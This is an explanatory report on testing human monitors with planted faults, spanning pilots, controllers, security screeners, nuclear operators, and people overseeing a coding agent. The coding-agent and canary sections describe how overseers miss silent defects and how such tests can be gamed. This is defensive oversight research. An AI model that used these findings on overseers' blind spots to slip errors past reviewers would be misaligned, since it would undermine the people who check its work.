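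A simple correlation can hide the effect of workload on fault detection if both low and high workload impair it. If an operator catches 60% of faults at a workload of 20, 85% at 50 and 60% at 80, the correlation between workload and detection is zero, although workload matters. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, warn that current methods of monitoring air traffic controllers do not reliably distinguish underload from overload. An employer who responded to a miss by reducing the controller's workload could therefore make further misses more likely, if the controller was already underloaded.

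### Where the monitor looks

An eye tracker records, many times a second, where a person is looking. The analyst marks out areas of the display, such as the airspeed scale, and adds up the time spent looking at each. This total is the dwell time, usually expressed as a percentage. The analyst can also calculate the time since the person last looked at an area.

Dwell time alone can be misleading because it doesn't show how long a pilot goes without looking at an instrument. A pilot who looks at the airspeed for one second in every five has a dwell time of 20% and never leaves it unwatched for more than four seconds. A pilot who stares at it for 12 seconds and then ignores it for 48 also has a dwell time of 20%, but could miss the whole fall from 135 knots to the stall warning, which takes 20 seconds. Time since the last look distinguishes the two pilots, and an assessor can compare it with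 the time left to act, as listed in the task table.

Gaze data can also set an upper limit on detection. Suppose a fault appears only as a change of wording on the autopilot's mode line, and pilots look at that line in time on 60% of approaches. Without an alarm or a colleague's help, they will catch at most about 60% of such faults, because people can hardly read small text without looking directly at it. For a crew, the analyst should combine both pilots' records. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the pilot monitoring divides their attention much as the pilot flying does, except that the two spend very different shares of their time looking at the attitude display. If both pilots neglect the thrust display, the second pilot adds no protection there.

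Eye movements may also indicate a person's state. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish disengagement, meaning giving a task less attention, from the loss of vigilance that comes with time. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the altitude, speed, heading or flap setting changed markedly for three seconds. The autopilot was supposed to make each change in the same direction as the one before, and participants had to say whether it had. The researchers assumed that people would disengage during long waits and lose vigilance as the session went on.

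They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing important was happening on the display:

| Eye movement | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid jumps between points | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations (pauses on one point) | Fewer and longer | Shorter, but about as many |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More, and longer |
| Eyelid opening | No clear change | Slightly narrower, but with large differences between people |

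The differences linked to waiting were small. The published estimates imply about 10% fewer jumps after the longest wait than after the shortest, compared with roughly 60% more blinks at the end of the session than at the start. Participants also reacted about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits, but were no less accurate. Neither speed nor accuracy clearly worsened over the session. The increase in blinking therefore reflects the passage of time, and perhaps tiredness, but is not evidence of poorer monitoring.

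Ficarella and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the eye movements whether a participant's next answer would be fast or slow. It was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained and tested it separately on each person's data, so the result doesn't show that it would work on anyone new. They also left out the trials in which a participant gave no answer, about 10% of the total, although these were the closest thing in the experiment to missed faults.

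### Looking straight at the obstacle

In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at it, which makes the study the hardest case for any measure based on gaze. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour of reliable automated driving, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed the obstacle.

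The 21 drivers were looking at the obstacle at the critical moment. The reminders had improved their gaze but had not corrected their belief that the car would deal with the obstacle. A carmaker that judged the reminders by drivers' gaze would have concluded that they worked.

Questions about situation awareness might have worked better, but only if researchers had asked the drivers what the car would do about the obstacle. Some might then have revealed that they expected the car to brake or steer. Asking what was in front of them would not have revealed this, since they could presumably have answered correctly. But asking what the car would do might also have made a driver realise the danger, so researchers would have to ask some drivers and let others meet the obstacle without being asked. The comparison could then show whether a group's expectations predict its crashes, but not which driver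 will crash.

### Brain activity, heart rate and wearables

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and, unlike a questionnaire, doesn't interrupt the work. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) used EEG to calculate an index of vigilance. They first gave 13 students the psychomotor vigilance task. The index was lower when reactions were slower, but the correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

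They then tested professional air traffic controllers and report results for ten of them. The controllers supervised highly automated simulated traffic based on real flights at Munich. For each controller, the researchers trained a program to tell the first five minutes of a 15-minute run from the last five, then applied it to the same controller's later 45-minute runs. Its accuracy was as high as 84%.

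This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program learned to recognise time on task and the researchers did not check it against conflicts between aircraft that the controllers missed. They had also asked each controller two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes of the training run, so the program may partly have learned to recognise someone answering questions. The 84% is also the accuracy at the cut-off that worked best on the test data, whereas an employer would have to choose a cut-off in advance. The study's more useful result is that electrode positions chosen from the students' data also worked for the controllers, and as few as two electrodes did nearly as well as the full set, although each controller still needed a training run.

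Festa and colleagues found that, in 29 people, an EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after they allowed for workload, task difficulty and performance, but a measure of blood oxygen in the brain did not. EEG was also 76% accurate at distinguishing people doing the tasks from people monitoring automation. This is probably easier than telling an attentive monitor from an inattentive one, because someone working by hand moves and thinks differently from someone who only watches.

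Aich and colleagues used a sports watch, which is more practical than an EEG cap, to record heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, blood oxygen, breathing rate and a stress score. They combined these measures into an index of strain, which they calculated for 38 controllers before and after a shift and for 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. The index fell clearly over the simulator sessions, but its fall over real shifts was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.084). When the researchers applied each group's weights to the other, the fall was significant in both groups. Each of five machine-learning models failed to transfer between the groups in at least one direction.

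The meaning of the fall in the index is uncertain. Aich and colleagues suggest that monotonous work lowers the body's arousal and vigilance together, but they acknowledge that the time of day or relief at finishing could also explain the fall. Among the trainees, however, a higher index went with slower reactions (a correlation of 0.63), so judging by reaction time, a fall would suggest better vigilance. Among the working controllers, the index had no clear relation to reaction time. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell from a falling index whether a controller needed a break.

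None of the three classification methods in the next table had to predict missed faults:

| Method | Tested on new people? | What it had to distinguish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements (Ficarella and colleagues) | No | Fast and slow answers | Up to 56% correct |
| EEG (Sebastiani and colleagues) | No, only on new runs by the same people | Early and late parts of a run | Up to 84% correct |
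| Watch-based index (Aich and colleagues) | Yes, between controllers and trainees | Before and after a shift or session | Significant difference in both groups |

Time on task is a poor substitute for counting misses because people can tire without missing more. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), military personnel searched sonar images for threats during more than 24 hours awake. With software that highlighted possible targets, the 36 people included in the analysis detected threats about as accurately when tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A fatigue sensor would have flagged people who were still detecting threats about as well as before, and a supervisor who asked them how sure they were would have learned less from their answers.

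Even a sensor that did recognise inattention would raise mostly false alarms if inattention were rare, just as few of the actions Ana reviewed were faults. If a controller is inattentive for 50 minutes out of 1,000 and the sensor is right 84% of the time, whether the controller is attentive or not, only about 22% of its warnings will be correct.

### Explaining a miss and predicting one

Indirect measures are most useful after a miss, when the assessor knows what went wrong but not why. Suppose a simulator crew lets the speed fall to the stall warning after the throttle failure, and the gaze record shows that neither pilot looked at the airspeed for 25 seconds. The assessor should then find out what they were doing instead. They had too much to do if they were absorbed in a checklist, but they may have disengaged if they had no other task and their eyes moved little and settled on one point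 for long periods. The evidence linking this gaze pattern to disengagement is still thin.

If the pilots did look at the airspeed, asking them questions is more useful than measuring gaze. A pilot who can't say what the speed was probably looked without taking it in, while one who knows the speed but thinks the thrust is normal has misinterpreted it. The assessor should ask these questions in a separate run or of a similar crew, since stopping the simulation during the failure would make it impossible to see whether the crew catches it. If a pilot answers everything correctly and still does nothing, the cause is something these measures can't explain, such as reluctance to overrule a captain.

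NASA-TLX ratings can show that a whole shift was exhausting or dull, but not what happened at the moment of a miss. EEG and heart rate may eventually help identify people too tired to work safely, but they can't yet explain a particular miss.

None of these measures can replace a test of detection. Gaze comes closest, because it can show that a monitor didn't look at the only place where a fault appeared and so couldn't have caught it. But it can't show that someone who did look would have recognised the fault and acted, as the 21 drivers demonstrated. An assessor can find that out only by giving the monitor a fault to catch.

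## Testing monitors with planted faults

A planted fault is one an assessor introduces on purpose to see whether the monitor catches it. This lets the assessor test the monitor without waiting for a reliable system to fail.

### Building the test

The assessor first chooses faults from the task analysis, preferring those that would be serious if missed and that leave the monitor time to act. In the landing example, a nose that fails to rise at 50 feet would make a poor test, because nearly every pilot would respond too late and the assessor would learn little about any of them. The throttle failure would work better, since the pilot has more than 20 seconds before the stall warning. The faults should come from several rows of the task table, because a pilot who always catches a falling airspeed may still overlook a wrong autopilot mode.

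The assessor then writes down what the monitor must say or do to show that they have detected each fault, which researchers call a behaviour marker. For the throttle failure, the marker might be calling out the speed or adding thrust before the airspeed falls to 125 knots. The assessor must define the marker before the test, because otherwise a scorer who knows about the fault could count any glance at the thrust display as detection. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, point out that markers also depend on working practices. If an airline expects pilots to speak up whenever the aircraft can't meet its next height limit, a pilot's silence is evidence of a miss. Without such a rule, the pilot may have noticed the problem and seen no need to mention it.

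The next step is to embed the faults in realistic work that includes other duties and long stretches without faults. Everyone else in the scenario needs a script, so that a helpful colleague doesn't give the fault away. Finally, the assessor records hits, misses and how long each response took, and counts false alarms in the stretches without faults.

### The NASA experiment

Billman and colleagues gave this kind of test to 19 first officers from a major US airline, all qualified on the Boeing 737. Each flew four descents in the airline's training simulator as the pilot monitoring, two before an hour of training and two after it. The captain in the next seat worked for the researchers. He made scripted mistakes and otherwise waited for the participant to point out problems. To hide his role, the researchers had him arrive as if he were another participant. They told participants the study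 was about how pilots contribute to safety and did not mention monitoring.

The researchers worked with senior pilots to design 15 events for the participant to catch during the four descents. Some were the captain's mistakes, such as selecting an autopilot mode that would not follow the controller's instructions. Others came from outside the cockpit, such as a false glideslope that led the aircraft below the correct path.

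The researchers graded each response on up to four levels and counted the top two as success. The markers for two of the events were roughly these:

| Score | Crew receives a wrong altimeter setting | Captain asks for flaps while the aircraft is too fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (ideal) | Questions the setting or height, and sees the need to break off the approach before leaving the clouds | Points out the speed and waits |
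| 3 (less than ideal) | Asks to break off after leaving the clouds | Waits without saying why |
| 2 (undesirable) | Asks to break off only when the ground warning sounds | Sets the flaps, then moves the lever back |
| 1 (bad) | Leaves the captain to decide, or lets the approach continue | Sets the flaps too early |

These markers cover both whether a pilot detects a fault and how the pilot handles it. In another event, a pilot who noticed and said that the aircraft would be too high at the next waypoint, but didn't ask the controller to relax the limit, got a failing score of 2. An assessor who wants to know whether people need better displays or more practice in speaking to controllers should score detection and handling separately.

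Overall, the pilots handled 68% of the events successfully, with individual rates ranging from 29% to 93%. Success rates varied just as widely between events, and the events with the highest and lowest rates both involved autopilot modes. All 18 pilots who faced an unarmed approach mode dealt with it in time, though 14 did so later than ideal. Only five of 16 succeeded when the captain left the autopilot in a mode that would level the aircraft at 14,000 feet, although the controller had already cleared it down to 11,000.

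Flying hours could not be used in place of the test. Pilots with more hours tended to score slightly worse before the training (a correlation of −0.41), although with so few pilots this could be chance.

### What the training and the display change did

The training was based on the NASA sensemaking cycle, which pilots applied to the descents they had just flown. They also criticised a video of another pilot's monitoring. Their average score then rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4, which was statistically significant. Thirteen of the 19 pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. They successfully handled 80 of 143 planned events before the training and 103 of 142 after it, although the researchers could not score 18 of the events. The average time they took to handle an event successfully hardly changed, going from 103 seconds to 97.

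The size of the improvement is hard to estimate because the events before and after the training were different. Ten pilots flew into Washington Dulles first and Las Vegas second, and the other nine did the reverse. On the Dulles events, pilots who had already had the training scored 0.77 points higher than those who had not yet had it (3.28 against 2.51), but on the Las Vegas events the difference was only 0.02 points (3.19 against 3.17). The pilots who flew to Dulles first may have been weaker, which would have exaggerated the gain at Dulles and hidden a similar gain at Las Vegas. Averaging the two differences cancels out any such difference between the groups and leaves an improvement of about 0.4 points.

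That improvement may not be due to the training. The study had no untrained group, so practice in the first two descents could have produced the same result. By the second session the pilots also knew that the researchers were interested in monitoring, and they were flying with a captain who had already made several mistakes. Billman and colleagues acknowledge the lack of an untrained group and the familiar captain. The pilots with the lowest initial scores improved most, which would happen even without training if some of them had been unlucky the first time.

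Potter's *Effects of Online Training on Aircrew Monitoring Behaviors* (2011) did include a comparison group. Of 40 military helicopter pilots, some took a 20-minute online course on monitoring while the others spent 20 minutes reading an article about aviation safety. Researchers then watched videos of their simulator flights and scored four behaviour markers, including how often crews made the expected call-outs. The trained pilots monitored better on these markers. Although the course was different, the result makes it more plausible that training contributed to the NASA improvement.

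Billman and colleagues also tested the effect of switching off the flight director, a set of cues on the attitude display that shows a pilot how to steer. They did this because some instructors worry that it holds the attention of the pilot monitoring, who should be looking more widely. The flight director was off on the participant's side for two of the four descents.

On the final approach, pilots spent 49% of the time looking at the main flight display with the flight director off and 41% with it on. This difference ran against the prediction that they would look more widely without it, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Perhaps pilots without the steering cues spent longer working out the aircraft's position from the scales on the same display. Their average score on the planted events was almost identical, at 3.05 with the flight director off and 3.02 with it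 on. The experiment therefore does not support switching the flight director off to improve monitoring.

### Planted defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, applied the same approach to people overseeing an AI agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks and defective code that failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told everyone in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

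One silent defect was in a program that totaled gym members' bills. The program ignored refunds, so a member who paid a charge and then got the money back still appeared to owe it. Anyone could have exposed the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three programs had done, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second. Success rates differed far more between tasks than between rounds. Nine of 12 people (75%) resolved the billing defect, but only one of 12 (8%) resolved the defect in a program that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

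The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest loss came between the first two stages. Most people checked the code, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to look again. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen and didn't realise what it meant. The hit rate of 39% alone would not show why people missed defects, and an employer would need different remedies for someone who tests the wrong thing and someone who misunderstands the results.

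Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people whether they are sure would therefore have caught few of the misses. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Some of that difference may be because finding a defect made them feel thorough.

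Time on task distinguished success from failure most clearly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. However, the longer time includes correcting the defect and testing the correction, so it doesn't show that slowing people down would help them find more defects. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%) than when they failed (43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

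Gaze and heart measurements were much less informative. Across all participants, eyes paused on fewer points per minute in successful tasks than in failed ones, but the 16 people who had one success and one failure showed the opposite pattern. Heart and breathing measurements from a sports watch did not reliably differ between successes and failures, or between correct and defective code. Participants' arousal fell gradually over the session, apparently as they settled in.

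### How many planted faults are enough

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of faults, an employer can plant 29 faults and check that the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* faults in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% would catch 28 in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row 4.7% of the time, so a monitor with a miss rate of 10% or more would pass the 29-fault test less than 5% of the time. To claim a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, the monitor has to catch 59 in a row.

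A longer test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Faults needed to claim below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Good monitors often fail the shortest test. Someone who misses only 5% of faults meets a 10% standard, but has a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted faults. With 61 faults and two misses allowed, the chance of passing rises to 41%. An employer who wants to avoid failing competent people has to plant more faults or accept a weaker claim.

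Few experiments come close to these numbers for one person. The best pilot in the NASA experiment faced at most 15 events and handled 93% of them, so at the same level of confidence, this pilot's true failure rate could be nearly 30%.

It is easier to test how well a group of people monitors a system than how well any one of them does. An airline that wants to know whether its pilots would catch the throttle failure could give that fault to 29 randomly chosen pilots. If all of them caught it, the airline could claim that fewer than 10% of its pilots would miss it in those conditions. It could conclude almost nothing about any particular pilot or about other faults.

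### Why results may not carry over to real work

Planted faults are usually much more common than real ones. The NASA pilots encountered 15 events in about two hours of simulator sessions, and four of the six programs in the coding experiment were defective. Because people are less likely to report a target when targets are rare, both groups would probably catch fewer faults in ordinary work. Lengthening the test to space out the faults helps, but having a pilot fly for months between faults is impractical.

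People also check more carefully when they expect a test. One participant in the coding experiment told Dissanayake and colleagues that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The researchers found signs that this effect fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, silent defects were no easier to catch after a visible failure than before one. Even so, the first-round rate of 28% is probably a better guide to unsuspecting users than the second-round rate of 51%. Giving each person only one fault avoids the problem.

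Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, since assessors can plant only faults they have thought of and know how to score. Each silent defect in the coding experiment broke a written requirement in one short program. In real work, an agent may be working on a project with thousands of files and misunderstand a requirement that nobody wrote down. A test can also be too hard. The NASA captain gave less help than most real captains would, so an ordinary crew might have handled more than 68% of the events.

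Differences between faults can make it almost impossible to compare people. Each participant in the coding experiment faced two silent defects. Based on the overall results, people would resolve an average of 1.25 defects if given the billing defect and one that 50% of people caught, but only 0.33 if given the merged classes and one that 25% caught. If an employer gave one of these pairs to each of two applicants, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the difficulty of the defects.

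Experts can't reliably judge whether faults are equally difficult. The designers of the NASA events paired them to be about equally hard, but pilots handled 60% of the events in the Dulles descents and 78% of those in the Las Vegas ones. Dissanayake and colleagues first tested their tasks on other participants but did not discover how much the tasks differed in difficulty. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same faults, though people may then warn their colleagues about them. The NASA researchers made their pilots promise not to discuss the study until ten days after it ended.

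Chance adds to the apparent differences between people. If all 19 NASA pilots had been equally good, with a 68% chance of handling each of 14 events, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically have been about 46 percentage points. The actual gap was 64 points, from 29% to 93%. The pilots probably did differ in ability, but by much less than that gap suggests.

Neither experiment's results include how often people raised false alarms, so d′ cannot be calculated. A pilot who questioned everything the captain did would have scored well. The coding experiment included two correct programs, in which the researchers could count unnecessary changes. Future studies should report these counts.

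### Planting faults during real duty

Airports avoid several of these problems by testing security officers while they work. The officers look at X-ray images of passengers' bags, which almost never contain a weapon. A system called threat image projection adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of these X-rays. Hofer and Schwaninger describe the feedback officers receive in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. An officer who doesn't report the projected threat within a set time sees a message saying they missed it. The system also confirms each hit and notifies officers when they have raised an alarm on a bag with no projected image. Someone then has to search that bag, because it might contain a real threat.

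Officers can't prepare for a test that may come with any bag. The base rate is also less of a problem than in a simulator. Projection makes threats more common, but it does so on every shift, so officers search for real weapons with the same habits that the test measures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) report that projection also increases officers' attention and motivation. Because it helps keep officers alert as well as measuring their performance, an airport that switched it off after good results could no longer rely on those results.

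Threat image projection depends on the images looking real. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out that an officer should not be able to spot a projected threat just from visual flaws in how the system inserted it. They found that people perceived two-thirds of the projected images as realistic. They conclude that the method still serves its purpose, but that airports should reduce the flaws and the implausible combinations of threat and bag.

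The remaining third could distort an officer's score considerably. Suppose an officer catches 80% of the realistic images and 95% of the unrealistic ones, because they look odd. The overall score would be 85%, but the officer would miss one real weapon in five. An airport can reduce this error by scoring only the images that officers can't distinguish from real threats. It can also send people through the checkpoint with dummy weapons to see whether officers with high projection scores catch more of them, which ratings of realism can't show.

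Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output and recording whether the person overseeing it catches them. Employers could respond to a miss with a break, a change of duties or more training. The method suits software because a program can insert an error into a proposed edit and cancel the edit if the person approves it, whereas planting an error in the throttle of a passenger aircraft would be unsafe.

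A single missed canary (a planted error) is not enough to show that a monitor's judgement has degraded, although Mitchell and colleagues call a missed canary direct evidence of this. Suppose an employer plants five errors a day and a monitor steadily misses 10% of them. The monitor will miss at least one on 41% of days without getting any worse. If each miss led to an enforced break, most of the breaks would be due to chance. The employer should look for a change in the miss rate over many canaries. The simplest test needs 29, which would take six days to plant at five a day.

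Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing people with planted errors is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. Reviewers whose pay depended on catching planted errors would learn to recognise them, much as security officers might learn to recognise the flaws in a projected gun. They could then score perfectly while missing the agent's own mistakes.

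### Testing whether oversight is legally effective

European law may soon give many organisations a reason to run such tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that a new law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

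The article doesn't specify how to establish that oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect the methods to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received training and a warning about the tendency to trust AI too much, and that there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who catch almost no errors. A complete list may also be impossible, since auditors could keep adding requirements about skills, working hours and other matters.

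In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode the system's decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the system's outputs. Langer and colleagues see this as the way to obtain real evidence of effectiveness, but warn that it takes money and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear whether an organisation would have to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

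The coding experiment shows why a clear answer on a checklist may not be enough. An auditor could have ticked the boxes for training, awareness and authority, because participants had been introduced to the system, explicitly warned that the automatic checks were incomplete, and given full power to change the code. Yet they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects and were usually confident when they failed. A checklist works for facts that an auditor can inspect, such as whether the stop button exists and who may press it. To find out whether people notice when they should press it, an auditor has to observe them.

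A test with planted faults still needs a pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations could defend almost any arrangement as compliant afterwards. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but sets no maximum miss rate. A regulator or standards body could set one for each kind of fault. Testing for a miss rate below 10% would take at least 29 planted faults. A 1% limit for the most dangerous faults would take at least 299, which only large organisations or groups of organisations could manage.

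An unfair output is harder to plant than an inaccurate one, because the assessor first has to choose a standard of fairness. The assessor must also plant the fault where someone could detect it. For a hiring system, the assessor could take a practice set of 400 applicants, lower all the women's scores by five points, and see whether the technician who compares groups reports it.

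## Estimating the probability that a monitor misses a fault

A nuclear power company can't plant 299 faults for every step of every emergency procedure, and the designer of a new plant has no operators to test. Both still need to know how often people will miss something, because a risk assessment that counts only broken pumps and valves makes a plant look safer than it is. They can get an estimate from human reliability analysis. The analyst uses a task analysis to find the steps where a person's failure could contribute to an accident, then estimates the probability that the person fails at each step, called the human error probability.

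### From a monitoring step to a number

Suppose operators have just closed a relief valve, which releases excess pressure from a reactor's cooling system. If the valve leaks, someone has to notice and close another valve behind it. An analyst could estimate the probability that nobody does so with SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a simplified method that the NRC uses. Under the NRC's guidance, the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates the working conditions, adjusts the probability for them, allows for earlier failures and applies a minimum value.

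Noticing the leak is diagnosis, which has a base error probability of 0.01. Closing the other valve is action, which has a base error probability of 0.001. Boring and Blackman explain that the analyst multiplies the base value by a factor for each of eight conditions, which include the time available, stress and the quality of the displays. Poor conditions raise the probability of error, and some good ones lower it. Suppose the analyst doubles both values for stress, and also multiplies the diagnosis value by five because many other readings are changing. The chance of missing the leak is then 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1, and the chance of failing to close the valve is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002.

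An event tree combines the steps by following each possible sequence of success and failure:

| Operator notices the leak | Operator closes the other valve | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9) | Yes (0.998) | Leak stops | 0.898 |
| Yes (0.9) | No (0.002) | Leak continues | 0.002 |
| No (0.1) | – | Leak continues | 0.100 |

The probability that the leak continues is about 0.102. If the relief valve leaks once in every 1,000 closings, the risk assessment would include about one uncorrected leak in every 10,000 closings.

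### How three methods treat detection

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst using THERP divides a task into small steps, assigns each step an error probability and combines the probabilities in an event tree. To estimate the chance that operators fail to diagnose a plant fault, the analyst uses a curve on which that chance falls as the time available increases.

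SPAR-H is coarser and has no separate value for a missed indication. Its error probability of 0.01 covers the whole diagnosis, from observing the readings to deciding what to do about them. If operators miss 1% of planted faults, that doesn't confirm the SPAR-H figure, because some who notice a fault may still misinterpret it.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), treats detection separately. The version for assessing events and plant conditions divides human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, each with its own ways of failing. Its base probabilities come from a database of human errors that the NRC compiled. The NRC has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to this version. According to *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, the NRC developed IDHEAS because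 analysts were working on situations that existing methods did not cover.

The NRC's IDHEAS model also separates running out of time from making a mistake. It compares the time people need with the time they have, treating both as uncertain. Suppose operators have exactly five minutes to find the leak and need four on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. If the times follow a bell curve, operators will run out of time 16% of the time. If they also have a 2% chance of a mental error, the total chance of failure is 1 − (0.84 × 0.98), or about 18%. Most of that comes from running out of time, so better training in reading the displays would help little unless it also made the operators faster.

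### Adding a second checker

Two people who each miss 1% of faults will together miss 1% of 1%, or one fault in 10,000, only if the second person is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the first has missed. THERP has five levels of dependence for cases where one failure makes another more likely. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, in which *k* is the second person's usual miss rate. The table applies them to a *k* of 0.01.

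| Dependence | Formula | Share of the first person's misses that the second also misses | Faults both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

One person alone would miss 100 of the 10,000 faults. At high dependence, adding a second checker only halves that number, and a more skilful second checker hardly helps. If the second checker's usual miss rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, they would still miss about half of the faults that the first person missed. At low dependence, the same change would reduce the share they miss from 6% to 5%. An employer would gain far more by making the two checks less dependent.

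Sharing a display is one source of dependence between checkers. Suppose a display makes 2% of faults hard to see, and each checker misses half of these and catches all the others. Each checker then misses 1% of all faults, but the second misses half of the faults that the first missed, which is high dependence even if the two have never spoken.

A shared expectation can have a similar effect. If a supervisor has told both operators that maintenance explains an odd reading, both may dismiss the same real fault. The second checker may also trust the first. A programmer who sees that a colleague has approved a coding agent's edit may read it less carefully and miss a mistake they would have caught alone.

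THERP analysts choose a level by considering how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for the percentages behind the formulas and recommends revising them as data become available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park have begun estimating dependence from the errors of students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. Two of 15 students failed one information-gathering step and both failed the next, which suggests complete dependence. Five students failed a different step, and only one of them failed a particular later step, which suggests dependence of about 20%. Dependence tended to be weaker when the two actions involved different areas of the interface, which is consistent with a shared display increasing dependence.

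These results are preliminary, and each published estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both steps. Each student also performed both steps, so a generally weak student could fail both without one failure causing the other. The data therefore provide little evidence about two people checking each other.

### Predictions and real crews

The largest test of these methods is *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014). Fourteen licensed crews dealt with accidents in a nuclear control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. The scenarios involved either a burst steam generator tube or the loss of the steam generators' water supply. Thirteen teams of analysts used a variety of methods to produce 14 sets of predictions about where crews would fail. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

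Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the predictions differed by a factor of about 100 on average in the burst-tube scenarios and somewhat over 10 in the others. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so an analyst can't assume that any one method gives a safe upper limit.

The worst errors concerned events that were hard to detect. In one, seven crews had five minutes to notice that a relief valve was still leaking after they had closed it, while they moved on to other steps in their procedure. All seven missed the leak. One team of analysts had put the chance of failure at 0.025. If that had been right, the chance of all seven crews missing it would have been about six in a trillion. Even with the 0.1 from the worked example, it would have been one in ten million. The time limit was strict, since clearer signs of a leak would have appeared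 later, but the analysts knew about the limit when they made their estimate.

They wrongly assumed that a crew had finished diagnosing the fault once it had entered the right procedure. Another team made the same assumption about crews looking for a burst tube after the radiation indicators had failed. It estimated the chance that a crew would fail at 0.02, but seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. When the indicators worked, only one of the 14 had failed.

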